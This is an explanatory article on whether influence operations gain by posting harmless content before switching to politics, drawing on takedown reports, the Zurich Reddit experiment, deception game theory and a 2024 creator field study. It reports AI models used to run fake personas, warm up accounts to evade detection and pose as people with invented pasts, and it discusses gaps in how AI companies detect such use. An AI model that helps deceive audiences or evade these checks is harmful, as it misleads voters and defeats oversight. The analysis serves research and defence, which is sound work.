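An operator can also skip the harmless phase by taking over an account that has already been through it. Graphika's *The #Americans*, published days before the 2026 US midterms, covers three sets of X accounts linked to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China operation. One of the accounts, Coolture, had posted about Philippine culture and had more than 200,000 followers. It was dormant from 2022 to 2024. It later posted for and against Donald Trump and in support of the American Communist Party. Graphika concluded that the operators had bought, hijacked or otherwise repurposed it.

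Coolture's followers saw a harmless phase and then a switch, though the operators probably planned neither. This may be an example of the change of owner that Appel and colleagues thought conceivable. The takeover seems to have gained the operators followers more than trust, since most of the engagement came from other accounts in the network. People who had followed Coolture for Philippine culture also had no obvious reason to care about an American election.

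A smaller account, @speedysmm4547, had 13,700 followers but did better, regularly drawing responses from real users as well as fake ones. It replaced an account that X had removed, and Graphika thought the operators might have bought it, hijacked it or prepared it in advance as a reserve in case of a ban.

The best evidence of a planned preparatory phase comes from an operation aimed at Malaysia. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold election manipulation as a service. The operators used Claude to build a platform that managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, including software that kept each account looking real for a period before the operators used it. Because they wrote this delay into the code, researchers don't have to infer a plan from the order of posts, as they did with Army of Jesus.

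However, the delay was meant to evade X's detection systems. Anthropic lists this kind of "account warmup" under operational security, with other ways of evading detection. The platform's dashboards counted likes and views. An operator who can order views by the million doesn't need real people to trust an account first, and one request was for a million artificial views for an account belonging to the Malaysian prime minister.

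### Long engagement without a switch

In 2025, Anthropic banned an actor who had used Claude to run political personas as a commercial service for several clients. CISO2CISO, a cybersecurity site, quotes Anthropic as saying that the actor focused on "sustained long-term engagement" rather than virality. Claude decided when each of more than 100 personas should comment, like or share on Facebook and X. No post went viral, but the personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts.

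The operators had the patience that staged persuasion needs, but they didn't use a harmless phase. The personas promoted moderate political views, which the clients were paying for, and their likes and comments followed each client's political objectives. The total also doesn't show how often any one person met the same persona. Tens of thousands of accounts could mean many brief encounters, or brief encounters plus a smaller number of long acquaintances, and only the long acquaintances could build trust.

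### How far the content spread

OpenAI and Anthropic rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6. It measures how far content spread, not whether it persuaded anyone.

| Operation | Output | Audience or reaction | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Research Center (Russia) | Research, fake audio and other propaganda | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 | Johnson |
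| Fake journalists (Iran) | Almost 100 articles | Few comments or shares | 4 | Johnson |
| Radio Lengo Songo (Central African Republic) | Daily pro-Russian broadcasts | Local news outlets carried the content | 4 | Anthropic |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Website, social media posts, Telegram channels | Few views per post; 10,000–20,000 followers for most Telegram channels | Low 3 | OpenAI |
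| LKM Company (France) | 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement | 2 | Anthropic |
| Malaysian election platform (Turkey) | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No sign of spread to real communities | 2 | Anthropic |

The operations with the highest ratings got their material into channels that already had an audience. Radio Lengo Songo, for example, was a working FM station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, had set up in 2017. Anthropic found that genuine reach was widest where state media distributed the content.

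LKM Company, a French advertising agency, tried to create its own news sites as well as the content. It registered the sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and gave them invented reporters and more than 250 fake commenters. By 11 September, they were publishing nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The agency was rewriting ordinary news to add a political slant, including to stories that had none. Even if every site had been harmless until 11 September, readers would have had only a few months to get used to it.

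### Instant credibility on Reddit

An experiment on Reddit shows that inventing an identity takes little time. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI-run accounts to argue with people on r/changemyview, a forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. After the researchers disclosed the experiment to the forum's moderators, users objected strongly to being experimented on without their consent, and Reddit banned the accounts.

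*How Far Did They Go* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. The writer claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 42.9% of them, appealed to first-hand experience in 64.7%, and cited formal credentials in only 3.9%. Readers can't easily contradict a commenter who claims to have lived through something, and such a claim takes only one sentence to make.

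The comments were spread over 1,515 discussion threads, so the accounts rarely commented twice in the same one and had almost no time to develop a relationship with anyone. They also didn't need weeks of conversation to learn about the people they addressed, because other AI models had inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. A harmless phase gives a persuader time to learn such things, but on a public forum much of that information is already available.

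Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The accounts posted an average of 46 comments each, and publicly reported totals range from 6 to 12 deltas per account. So strangers with invented pasts did persuade some people, though on a forum where people go to hear opposing arguments. The totals don't show how much the invented identities contributed, since each account's deltas could have come from comments that used an identity or from comments that didn't. They also don't show whether an account that people had known for months would have done better.

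### Does AI make patience cheap?

So far, most operators seem to have used the money AI saves them to produce more content, not to add a harmless phase. That phase used to require months of paid work, so more operators might try it if AI does the work for almost nothing.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that AI has made operations faster, cheaper and larger, while quality and genuine reach have stayed low. One reason, according to OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo, is that an operator who can generate content still needs a credible way to put it in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024). LKM's 8,913 little-read articles fit this view, as does the success of operations that used existing outlets.

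Others expect AI to change more than the price of influence operations. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, says operators can now develop and deliver propaganda at unprecedented speed and scale. Kyle Crichton, a researcher at Georgetown University, told The New York Times that agents can also look more like human users. DiResta argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can improve the quality of foreign campaigns as well as increase their quantity, although it remains uncertain whether they influence public opinion.

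Anthropic's cases show one way that building trust slowly is becoming easier. Operators increasingly keep their instructions in files that the model rereads each session, and some reused the same political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. The same method could keep a persona's biography and opinions consistent for months without an employee having to remember them. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises a test of whether Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could run a whole campaign on simulated social media. The model still needed substantial human direction to manage its personas, but newer models have come out since.

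Cheap accounts also weaken the reason to be patient. Suppose a platform removes a tenth of an operator's accounts every month. After six months of harmless posting, 53% are left, so an operator who wants 1,000 accounts when the political posts begin has to start with about 1,900. An operator with human staff would pay for months of work on 900 accounts that never posted about politics. With AI, that loss hardly matters, but the operator could instead post about politics from all 1,900 accounts on the first day and replace them as the platform removed them. Waiting is worth it only if six months of harmless contact makes each surviving account almost twice as effective, or if harmless posts help accounts last longer.

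Operators who chose to wait would be hard to spot. Anthropic's systems look for signs such as campaign planning and the choice of targets, and a request for a month of jokes or recipes contains neither. Operators who run open-source models on their own computers don't send their requests to an AI company. Operators are therefore probably more patient than the known cases suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

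The market for influence may also favour speed. LKM and BBS both sold their services, and OpenAI thought the Iranian journalists resembled a commercial, for-hire campaign. A contractor can show a client a list of published articles or a dashboard of views within weeks, but it is harder to bill a client for trust. Elections also set deadlines. The 2025 persona service is the main exception, since it sold long engagement to several clients, but even its clients got political content throughout.

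## Why would a deceiver begin by telling the truth?

A deceiver might start with the truth so that people will believe a more valuable lie later, but this means giving up early chances to mislead them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more the deceiver would gain from the later lie, whether the audience will still be there, and how easily people can catch a lie.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are unknown. The adviser is either a friend who always tells the truth or an enemy with conflicting interests. Because promises are not enough to earn trust, an adviser becomes credible only by repeatedly giving accurate, valuable information or doing useful services. According to the summary in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022), the enemy first builds a reputation as a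 friend, then times the deceit to gain as much as possible. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual sequence in such models as trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust.

### A two-round example

Suppose an adviser sees how a coin has landed and reports heads or tails to a receiver, who then has to guess the result. An honest adviser always tells the truth, while a dishonest one wins the stake if the receiver guesses wrong and loses it if the guess is right. *When Less is More* (2025) analyses a game with payoffs of this kind and a single toss, so the adviser has no reputation to protect for later rounds.

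This game has two coin tosses, with a stake of 1 in the first round and k in the second. Both sides value a gain in round two as much as the same gain in round one. The receiver wants to guess right but doesn't know which kind of adviser this is. After each round, the receiver sees the coin and so discovers any lie.

If a receiver believes the adviser until the first lie, then ignores the adviser and guesses, the adviser wins half the time after that lie and gains 0 on average.

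| Dishonest adviser's plan | Round one | Round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie at once | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tell the truth, then lie | −1 | +k | k − 1 |

Telling the truth first is better when k − 1 is greater than 1, so k must be greater than 2. The second stake has to be more than double the first because a true first report leaves the adviser 2 worse off than a lie would. The adviser would gain 1 by lying, but loses 1 by telling the truth because the receiver guesses right.

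A receiver who thinks about the adviser's incentives may be less trusting but can still be deceived. Let k be 5, and suppose the receiver knows that 60 of every 100 advisers are honest. The 40 dishonest advisers will all lie in round two, because they no longer need to protect their reputations. The receiver should still follow the advice, because it will be right 60 times in 100. A dishonest adviser with a clean record can therefore count on winning 5 in round two. Telling the truth and then lying brings a total of 4, while lying at once brings 1, so all 40 tell the truth in round one.

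The receiver has now seen a true report, but all 100 advisers would have given one, and only 60 of them are honest. The receiver's belief that the adviser is honest therefore stays at 0.6. The receiver is still right to follow the advice in round two, because doing so is better than guessing. It wins the larger stake of 5 in 60 cases out of 100 and loses it in the other 40.

Now suppose that only 40 advisers in 100 are honest. If all 60 dishonest advisers told the truth in round one, the receiver would still put the chance that an adviser was honest at 0.4, and would not follow advice that was wrong 60 times in 100. The dishonest advisers would have given something up in round one and gained nothing from it, so each would do better to lie at once. But if all 60 lied at once, a true report would prove that an adviser was honest, so any dishonest adviser could gain 5 in round two by telling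 the truth in round one. Some dishonest advisers must therefore tell the truth in round one while others lie.

Let x be the number of dishonest advisers who tell the truth first. After a true report, belief in honesty is 40 / (40 + x). If this is above 0.5, the receiver follows the advice in round two, so telling the truth first brings 4 instead of 1 and more dishonest advisers will do it. If it is below 0.5, the receiver stops following the advice, and fewer will. x therefore settles at 40, where belief is exactly 0.5. This means two-thirds of the dishonest advisers tell the truth in round one. A true report raises belief in honesty only from 0.4 to 0.5, and it does so because the other 20 dishonest advisers lied and were identified.

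The dishonest advisers must also have no reason to prefer one plan to the other. With belief at 0.5, advice in round two is right half the time, so the receiver does equally well by following it or guessing the opposite, and can mix the two. If the receiver follows it 70% of the time, a dishonest adviser wins 5 in 70% of cases and loses 5 in 30%, for an average gain of 2. Subtracting the 1 lost in round one leaves a total of 1, the same as for lying at once.

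### What makes an honest start worthwhile

In the example, starting honestly helps a deceiver only if the stakes rise later. An election can raise the stakes for an influence operation, because a false story about a candidate is more useful in the last week than a year earlier. People can also raise the stakes themselves by trying an adviser out on small matters first. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) found that this caution can be sensible, although in its model the person receiving the advice has the hidden bias, not the adviser. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes start small and grow, which gives a biased recipient a reason to behave well early on. The stakes start smaller and grow faster when the possible conflict is larger. Starting small limits what a dishonest partner can take at first, but it also leaves the largest stake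 until last, when the partner has no further reason to behave well.

The deceiver must also expect the account to last long enough to use the trust it builds. If an account survives until round two with probability s, an honest start is worthwhile only when k is greater than 2/s. If 53% of accounts last six months, as in the earlier example of monthly removals, the later lie has to be worth about 3.8 times as much as the early one, instead of twice as much. An operator whose contract ends in three months has no reason to spend six months building a reputation.

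An honest start helps a deceiver most when people can check the early reports but not the later ones. If nobody could check the first report, lying in it would not hurt the adviser later, and telling the truth would not build a record. Suppose every stake is 1. An adviser whose first report is a lie wins 1, and then nobody listens. An adviser who tells the truth once and then gets away with three lies loses 1 and wins 3, for a net gain of 2, even though the stakes never rose.

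*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers who can be wrong by accident. Its examples are company insiders and financial gurus, whose private information is good but imperfect. Investors can't tell whether a false prediction from such a person was a lie or an honest error, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone fully finding out.

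An example with invented numbers shows how much this protects a liar. Suppose an honest guru is wrong 20% of the time, a dishonest one lies half the time and so is wrong 50% of the time, and investors start with a 0.6 probability that their guru is honest. In the coin game, one false report would reduce that probability to zero. Here, one wrong prediction reduces it to (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.38. One correct prediction raises it to 0.49 and a second to 0.61, slightly above where it started, so the guru can lie again.

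In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2019) ran an experiment with 579 people to test whether having a reputation at stake makes advisers more honest or more careful about how they lie. A player acting as project manager privately saw three cards, each with a 50% chance of showing a star. The manager then reported a number of stars to an investor, who decided whether to invest. Both players then saw one of the three cards at random, and a star meant that the investment had succeeded.

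A manager with no stars who announced three was certain to get caught, because any card would contradict the claim, but announcing two was safe because a blank card was also consistent with two stars. When managers stayed with the same investor for the whole session, they stopped telling the lies most likely to expose them, and investors often refused to invest again with managers they had caught. But managers told the deniable lies as often as before, and over 92% lied at least once.

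Many political falsehoods resemble the two-star announcement. No single event will disprove a page's claim that the government is hiding something, but its followers can easily check the date it gives for a local road closure. A page that reported road closures accurately and then turned to government secrets would be using checkable facts to support claims that nobody can check.

A deceiver with a good enough reputation may not need to hide the lies. In the model by Mathevet and colleagues, the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action, such as buying a product, whether or not it benefits the receiver. The sender generally becomes less likely to tell the truth as the sender's reputation improves. Above a certain level of reputation, the sender recommends buying every time. The receiver knows that a dishonest sender would do this but still buys, because the sender is probably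 honest.

### Wanting one answer

Sobel's enemy wants the receiver to be wrong, which doesn't describe a propagandist well. Someone who promotes a candidate wants people to vote for that candidate and doesn't mind if some of the reasons are true. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyses this kind of adviser. The biased adviser always wants the decision to go in one direction, while the good adviser wants whatever is best for the decision maker. Neither is perfectly informed.

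Under these assumptions, an adviser loses reputation by giving the advice a biased adviser would favour, even when it turns out to be correct, and gains reputation by giving the opposite advice, even when it turns out to be wrong. An account that secretly supports a candidate could therefore gain more trust by occasionally criticising that candidate than by posting jokes, because jokes don't go against anyone's interest.

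Good advisers also face pressure to protect their reputations. Morris gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist, sincerely thinks affirmative action is a bad policy, and recommends it anyway so that the policy maker will keep listening. If good advisers care enough about their reputations, their advice can stop conveying any information. A receiver therefore can't assume that an adviser with a spotless reputation is telling the truth, even if the adviser means well.

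### Do people trust a clean record too much?

In the coin game, the receiver knows that a dishonest adviser has a reason to wait before lying, and so discounts the good record, but real people may not. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had senders and receivers play a similar game for twenty rounds, with the fifth round worth several times as much as any other. In the main version, a fifth of the senders were computer programs that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more the further the receiver's answer was from the truth. After each round, receivers found out whether the message had been true.

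In several versions of the game, about a quarter of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. This tactic earned them more than any other strategy people tried, and most receivers who had seen no lie were not cautious in the fifth round. In the main version, 28% of human senders used it, about twice the share expected if everyone had reasoned perfectly.

Ettinger and Jehiel could account for the results by assuming that three quarters of players reasoned crudely. Receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time overall, and a crude reasoner would assume that each human had a 50% chance of lying in every round, regardless of what they had done before. Out of 100 senders, 20 would be honest programs, and on that assumption only about 5 of the 80 humans would get through four rounds without lying. A receiver who had seen four true messages would then be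 80% sure of facing an honest program. But a crude reasoner overlooks the humans who tell the truth for four rounds because they plan to lie in the fifth. If 28% of the 80 humans do this, at least 22 humans will have sent four true messages, and fewer than half of the senders who have done so are honest programs.

During the Second World War, German forces took over part of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept transmitting to Moscow. At first they included accurate and important reports, apparently so that Moscow would believe a false one when it mattered.

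The receivers in the main version did not know that human senders gained by misleading them, but did know that these senders lied about half the time. Followers of a meme page get no such warning, which probably makes them less suspicious. They also have less at stake in any one post and may not bother to check it. *The Confidence Game* draws on the same models to study how people delegate work to AI agents, and other researchers have run experiments with AI advisers.

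### A joke has no track record

In the coin game, a true report can raise trust because the receiver can compare it with the coin. A joke about Kermit the Frog makes no claim a reader can check, and honest and dishonest operators can post it equally well, so it shouldn't make the reader more confident that the account is honest.

Religious posts are a harder case. Sobel's receiver is unsure about the adviser's motives, and a page full of prayers may convince Christian readers that its owner shares their interests. But a hostile operator can copy a prayer without giving anything up. In the coin game, a true report proved little even though a dishonest adviser had to give up a gain and take a loss to make one.

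The Internet Research Agency's account for local news in Jackson, Mississippi, could more easily build a record of accuracy, because residents could check what it posted. But it later switched to gun rights, and readers may not have thought that accurate local news made it reliable on that subject. The models avoid this problem by assuming that an adviser's motives stay the same from one decision to the next. Atakan and colleagues note that their version suits related decisions, such as a series of investments. A chatbot that gives good tax advice for a month and then bad tax advice fits that assumption much better than a page that moves from jokes to elections.

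If jokes do make people easier to persuade, the explanation has to come from psychology instead. Three theories are often relevant to staged persuasion, though only one began with an experiment.

### Agreeing to something small

People who have agreed to a small request are sometimes more likely to agree to a larger one, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. For *Compliance Without Pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about household soaps. Three days later, the same caller asked whether five or six men could come to the house for two hours and list everything in the cupboards. Of the women who had answered the questions, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who had not been called before.

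With another group, the caller asked for nothing. He introduced himself, described the organisation and the survey, and said he only wanted to acquaint them with it. This is close to a harmless phase. Later, ten of the 36 women in that group (27.8%) agreed, compared with eight of the 36 who had not had the friendly call. That difference is too small to show that the call helped. One phone call is a weak substitute for months of contact, but the result suggests that the women's own act of helping mattered more than familiarity with the caller.

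Freedman and Fraser's other experiment makes trust an even less likely explanation for the effect. They asked residents to display a small sign about safe driving or to sign a petition. Two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Of those who had accepted the small sign about driving, 76% agreed, compared with about 17% of people whom nobody had approached before. Even among those who had signed a petition about keeping California beautiful, nearly half agreed. The residents had never met the person who made the second request, so they couldn't have been repaying someone they had come to trust. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request may begin to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

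Later studies found weaker effects. Beaman and colleagues (1983) combined roughly the first fifteen years of research and found a small average effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite effect. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) found that fewer people agreed to the larger request when the same person made it immediately after the small one than when there was no small request.

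The effect could still apply to an influence operation that asks its followers to do things. Army of Jesus first asked readers to "Like for a Christian American" and later to "Like for Trump". Someone who liked the first post had taken a small public step, and liking the second was only a slightly bigger one. Followers who only scrolled past the jokes had agreed to nothing, so the effect gives no reason to expect them to be easier to persuade.

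### Feeling acquainted

Horton and Wohl (1956) introduced the idea of parasocial relationships in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*, an essay about radio and television. They observed that presenters often spoke to the audience as if to one friend, with small talk and what seemed like personal confidences. Because the presenter appeared regularly and behaved predictably, viewers could feel that they shared a history with the presenter. They might come to believe they knew the presenter better than others did.

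One of their examples was *Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme whose host addressed her listeners as a lonely woman speaking to the man she loved. She received thousands of letters proposing marriage. Horton and Wohl did not measure whether these listeners were easier to persuade, and letters from the most devoted fans are weak evidence about the rest of the audience. Their essay explains how a one-sided bond could form without the performer giving the audience any useful information.

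Later experiments tested whether such bonds can change attitudes. Schiappa, Gregg and Hewes (2005) found that students expressed less prejudice against gay men after watching television series that featured gay men prominently. They argued that viewers could learn from characters on screen much as they might from people they met. But the programmes portrayed gay men sympathetically, so the persuasion was present throughout the series rather than following a harmless phase.

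This kind of trust also needs a persona. People can more easily feel they know a make-up artist who talks to the camera every day than a page that reposts Bible verses under a logo. They may feel attached to the community around the page instead, and that attachment could survive a change of owner.

### When nobody seems to be selling anything

Harmless content may also help because it gives people no reason to be on their guard. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that people learn over their lives how advertisers, salespeople and others try to influence them. People have reason to use this knowledge only when they recognise an attempt, and they may then discount the message, think less of the source or go along with the attempt anyway.

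Other researchers have tested parts of Friestad and Wright's theory. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) asked people to judge a shop assistant who flattered a customer. People found the assistant less sincere when they could easily see an ulterior motive, as when the compliment came before a purchase instead of after it. Those who were busy with another task were less likely to use what they knew about sales tactics. Someone half-reading a feed is similarly distracted.

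Readers can't see a motive during a harmless phase, so they may form a good opinion of the account without asking why it exists. But the theory doesn't imply that they will stay off guard after the switch. Friestad and Wright also described a "change of meaning", in which people who learn that something is a persuasion tactic start to see it differently. A follower who notices the first political post may look back on a year of prayers as a way of selling a candidate, and trust the account less than they would trust a stranger's. This would be less likely if the switch were gradual, or if the political posts were in the same style as the jokes.

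## Do people who follow mostly apolitical sources become easier to persuade?

People can pick up political views from creators who rarely talk about politics, but there is little evidence that the apolitical content makes the political content more persuasive. The most informative study is a field experiment from the 2024 US election campaign. People who followed mostly apolitical creators changed about as much as people who followed mostly political ones, despite seeing far fewer political videos. One possible explanation is that they trusted the apolitical creators more, but there are others.

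### Paying people to follow creators

Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December 2024, they encouraged most participants to follow five creators who were new to them. They randomly assigned each of these participants to a pool of mostly political, mostly apolitical or non-political creators, and an algorithm picked the five from that pool that best suited the person's interests.

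The mostly political creators covered the news from a progressive and often partisan point of view. The mostly apolitical ones usually made videos about subjects such as food, fashion and celebrities, but fellowships from the Better Internet Initiative (BII) also paid them to make about ten videos on climate change, democracy, the economy or public health. The non-political creators posted content such as comedy, travel and animal videos. An AI model later classified as political 77% of the mostly political creators' videos, 20% of the mostly apolitical creators' and 10% of the non-political creators'.

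Some participants got only a recommendation, and others got $1 for each creator they followed. A third group could earn $20 in each of nine fortnightly quizzes by correctly answering at least four of five questions about their creators' videos. The questions avoided politics so that the quizzes would not teach any. Only the people offered quizzes watched a lot, about 60 videos each over the whole period, so the main results come from them, roughly 360 people for each type of creator.

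A control group about twice that size received no recommendations. Another group received a newsletter about the issues the BII's fellows covered, sent every two weeks by text and email. Everyone answered surveys in August, again shortly before the election, and again in January.

### What changed

The table compares the three quiz groups. The middle three rows show differences from the control group.

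| | Mostly apolitical creators | Mostly political creators | Non-political creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of videos that were political | 20% | 77% | 10% |
| Policy views just before the election | 0.05 SD to the left | 0.02 SD to the left | 0.10 SD to the right |
| Gave to a liberal cause in January | +13 points | +8 points | +6 points |
| Reported voting for Kamala Harris | −2 points | +3 points | −4 points |
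| Trustworthiness of the creators in January, out of 5 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Chmel and colleagues report that progressive creators moved their followers' policy views to the left by a little over 0.1 SD, compared with people who followed non-political creators. The gap was 0.15 SD for followers of mostly apolitical progressive creators and 0.12 SD for followers of mostly political ones. Neither of these two groups differed significantly from the control group. About two-thirds of the first gap and four-fifths of the second came from the non-political group moving to the right. Both gaps had disappeared by January.

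The donations are stronger evidence. In January, participants could divide $100 between up to two of ten non-profit organisations, and the researchers paid out 50 of these choices, selected at random. In the control group, 61% gave to a liberal cause. The share was about 10 percentage points higher on average among people who had followed progressive creators. Chmel and colleagues made 94 comparisons in all, and the results for donations and for an increase in political knowledge held up best after they corrected for the number of comparisons. For some of the attitude results, they put the chance of a false positive at up to 30%.

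But the non-political group also gave more often to liberal causes than the control group, although its policy views had moved the other way in October. On this measure, the mostly political group was only 3 points ahead of the non-political group, which could easily be chance. An index that also counted gifts to conservative causes showed a clear difference between the two groups.

The results on voting are weaker. People who followed mostly political creators were about 6 points more likely to report voting for Harris than people who followed non-political ones, but only about 3 points more likely than the control group. They were no more likely to report voting for Democrats in the House of Representatives, and were less likely than the non-political group to report voting for Democrats in the Senate. Chmel and colleagues are therefore cautious about the Harris result. Following mostly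 apolitical creators had no clear effect on vote choice. None of the groups became more likely to register, vote or protest, and official voter records confirmed this for registration and turnout.

### Three times as persuasive?

Chmel and colleagues report that apolitical creators were three times as persuasive per political video as partisan ones, a figure that comes from their results on how people felt about the two parties. Gizmodo's *‘Non-Political’ Creators Have Outsized Influence on Audience’s Politics, Study Finds* described the result more broadly, as about three times as much influence on viewers' political beliefs.

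Just before the election, the mostly apolitical group was 0.09 SD more favourable to the Democrats than the non-political group, and the mostly political group was 0.13 SD more favourable. The mostly apolitical creators had the larger effect only when each effect is divided by the percentage of videos that were political (20% for the mostly apolitical creators and 77% for the mostly political ones). By that measure, their effect was nearly three times as large.

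This division doesn't isolate persuasiveness, because people were randomly assigned to a type of creator, and the types differed in more than how many political videos they made. For example, 58% of the mostly political creators' videos covered politicians or parties, compared with 4% of the mostly apolitical creators' videos. A video mocking a senator counts as political but may not change anyone's views on family leave, one of the policy questions.

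The first few political videos people watch may also have most of the effect, whoever makes them. Sixty videos from mostly apolitical creators would include about 12 political ones, and 60 from mostly political creators about 46. If the first 12 moved a viewer by 0.1 SD and the other 34 added nothing, the apolitical creators would appear almost four times as persuasive per political video, even if viewers trusted both types of creator equally. There is some evidence for such diminishing returns. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Levendusky in which a second dose of partisan news polarised people further, but by less than the first.

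The estimates are also imprecise. On policy views, the mostly apolitical group was 0.03 SD to the left of the mostly political group, with a 95% confidence interval between roughly 0.10 SD to the right and 0.15 SD to the left. The two types of creator may have been equally persuasive overall, but either could have been much more persuasive than the other.

Chmel and colleagues conclude that campaigns may get more for their money from creators who rarely discuss politics. That could be true even if trust plays no role, because a campaign that pays for each political video may get less from each additional one. If diminishing returns are the reason, however, the campaign could do just as well by paying political creators for fewer videos.

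### Did trust make the difference?

Chmel and colleagues suggest that the apolitical creators persuaded people through trust, and the political creators through how much they posted. In January, participants rated the mostly apolitical creators 0.29 points more trustworthy than the mostly political ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who rated their progressive creators as more trustworthy, or felt more connected to them, also changed their views more.

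The other ratings make it less likely that apolitical content earned this trust. People trusted the non-political creators less than the mostly apolitical ones, by 0.23 points in January, when they should have trusted them most if staying out of politics builds trust. People also didn't feel noticeably closer to the mostly apolitical creators than to the mostly political ones, which makes it less likely that a stronger parasocial relationship explains the difference in trust.

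The mostly apolitical creators stood out from the non-political ones as more informative, but not as more interesting. This fits trust based on accuracy better than trust based on liking. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since the BII chose its fellows partly for their rapport with their audiences.

Persuasion could also have led to trust. People gave these ratings after they had started watching, and coming to agree with a creator might have made them rate that creator as more trustworthy. Chmel and colleagues tried to address this by predicting the ratings from participants' answers from August. The results pointed in the same direction but were less precise.

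The newsletter gives some idea of the effect the same issues could have without a creator to present them. Its readers were about 5 points more likely than the control group to give to a liberal cause. People who followed mostly apolitical creators were about 8 points more likely to give than the newsletter's readers, but the two groups did not differ significantly on policy views. The creators' advantage on donations might come from trust, but it might also come from the $20 quizzes, because the researchers did not pay anyone to read the newsletter.

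### Why the non-political group moved right

The most surprising result is that people who followed non-political creators moved to the right. Just before the election, they were more conservative on policy than the control group and rated Harris less favourably. The creators themselves probably did not cause this shift, because the AI model rated their videos as politically neutral on average.

Chmel and colleagues think the group moved right because it spent more time on social media. By January, its members reported spending about 13% more time on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube than the control group did. Participants leaned liberal, but the YouTube videos they watched were politically balanced, so watching more of them could have pulled people to the right, towards the centre. Alternatively, conservative videos may have been more persuasive than liberal ones that autumn.

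The evidence for either explanation is only indirect. The browsing histories show no change in the political mix of what the group watched, but they come mostly from YouTube. The AI model also relied on text, such as titles and transcripts, so it could have missed political memes without words. The shift in policy views may also be partly due to chance, since it was only marginally significant and had faded by January, but a broader index of political positions showed the pre-election shift more clearly.

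The people in this group had followed creators whose videos were neutral on average, so this result is not evidence that apolitical hosts covertly promote conservative ideas to their audiences. Gizmodo nonetheless linked it to the dominance of right-wing hosts on supposedly non-political shows, such as *The Joe Rogan Experience*.

The reason the non-political group shifted to the right also affects the estimates for the other groups. People who followed mostly apolitical creators spent about 13% more time on social media too. If the extra time moved their views to the right, their creators must have offset that shift. The non-political group is then the better comparison, and the creators' effect on policy views is about 0.15 SD. If the non-political group's shift was mostly chance, the control group is the better comparison, and the effect is about 0.05 SD and could be zero.

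### Mixing in politics is not the same as switching to it

The mostly apolitical creators in this experiment posted political videos among their usual ones from the start, so a new follower might have seen one in the first week. Participants therefore did not go through an initial period of only harmless content, which makes these creators more like the Internet Research Agency's mixed pages than like Army of Jesus.

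They were also sincere. The BII paid them and checked their facts, but they chose which of its issues to cover and spoke in their own voice. An operator posing as a make-up artist runs a risk that a real make-up artist with political opinions doesn't, because followers may discover the deception and stop trusting the account.

A sudden switch to politics can drive followers away even when the creator is genuine. Chmel and colleagues cite Kim and York (2025), who studied people who had long been frequent commenters on particular Instagram influencers' posts. When those influencers abruptly took up politics after the Israel–Hamas conflict, these commenters engaged with them less. An operator could therefore lose much of an audience just before trying to persuade it. The study measured engagement, so it doesn't show whether the followers who stayed were easier to persuade than strangers would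 have been.

The participants in the 2024 experiment had less reason to leave because they were earning money from the quizzes, though they kept watching several of their creators' YouTube videos a week after the last quiz. Chmel and colleagues expect people who choose a creator themselves to form a stronger bond, so their results may understate creators' influence on ordinary followers. However, someone who has to pass a quiz probably watches more attentively than someone scrolling through a feed, which would make the results overstate that influence.

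### Entertainment television in Italy

The gap between entertainment and politics was much longer in Italy. Silvio Berlusconi's private television network, Mediaset, showed only entertainment when it spread across the country in the early 1980s, and he did not run for office until 1994. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compares places that received the network earlier with places that received it later. People with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party in 1994, and the difference persisted for five elections.

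This is a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers decide who is exposed to something. It works only if the places that got Mediaset first were not already more likely to support someone like Berlusconi.

Durante and colleagues found that people who had watched entertainment television as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, and they argue that this left them more vulnerable to populist rhetoric. Berlusconi supplied years of entertainment and then asked for votes, which resembles staged persuasion, but they do not explain the voting result by viewers' trust in him.

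If that is right, Berlusconi could have benefited from the change in viewers without planning a switch to political content, or even expecting a political career. A rival populist who had never owned a television channel could have benefited too. That change would also take most of a childhood, so an operator who posts jokes for a year could not count on it.

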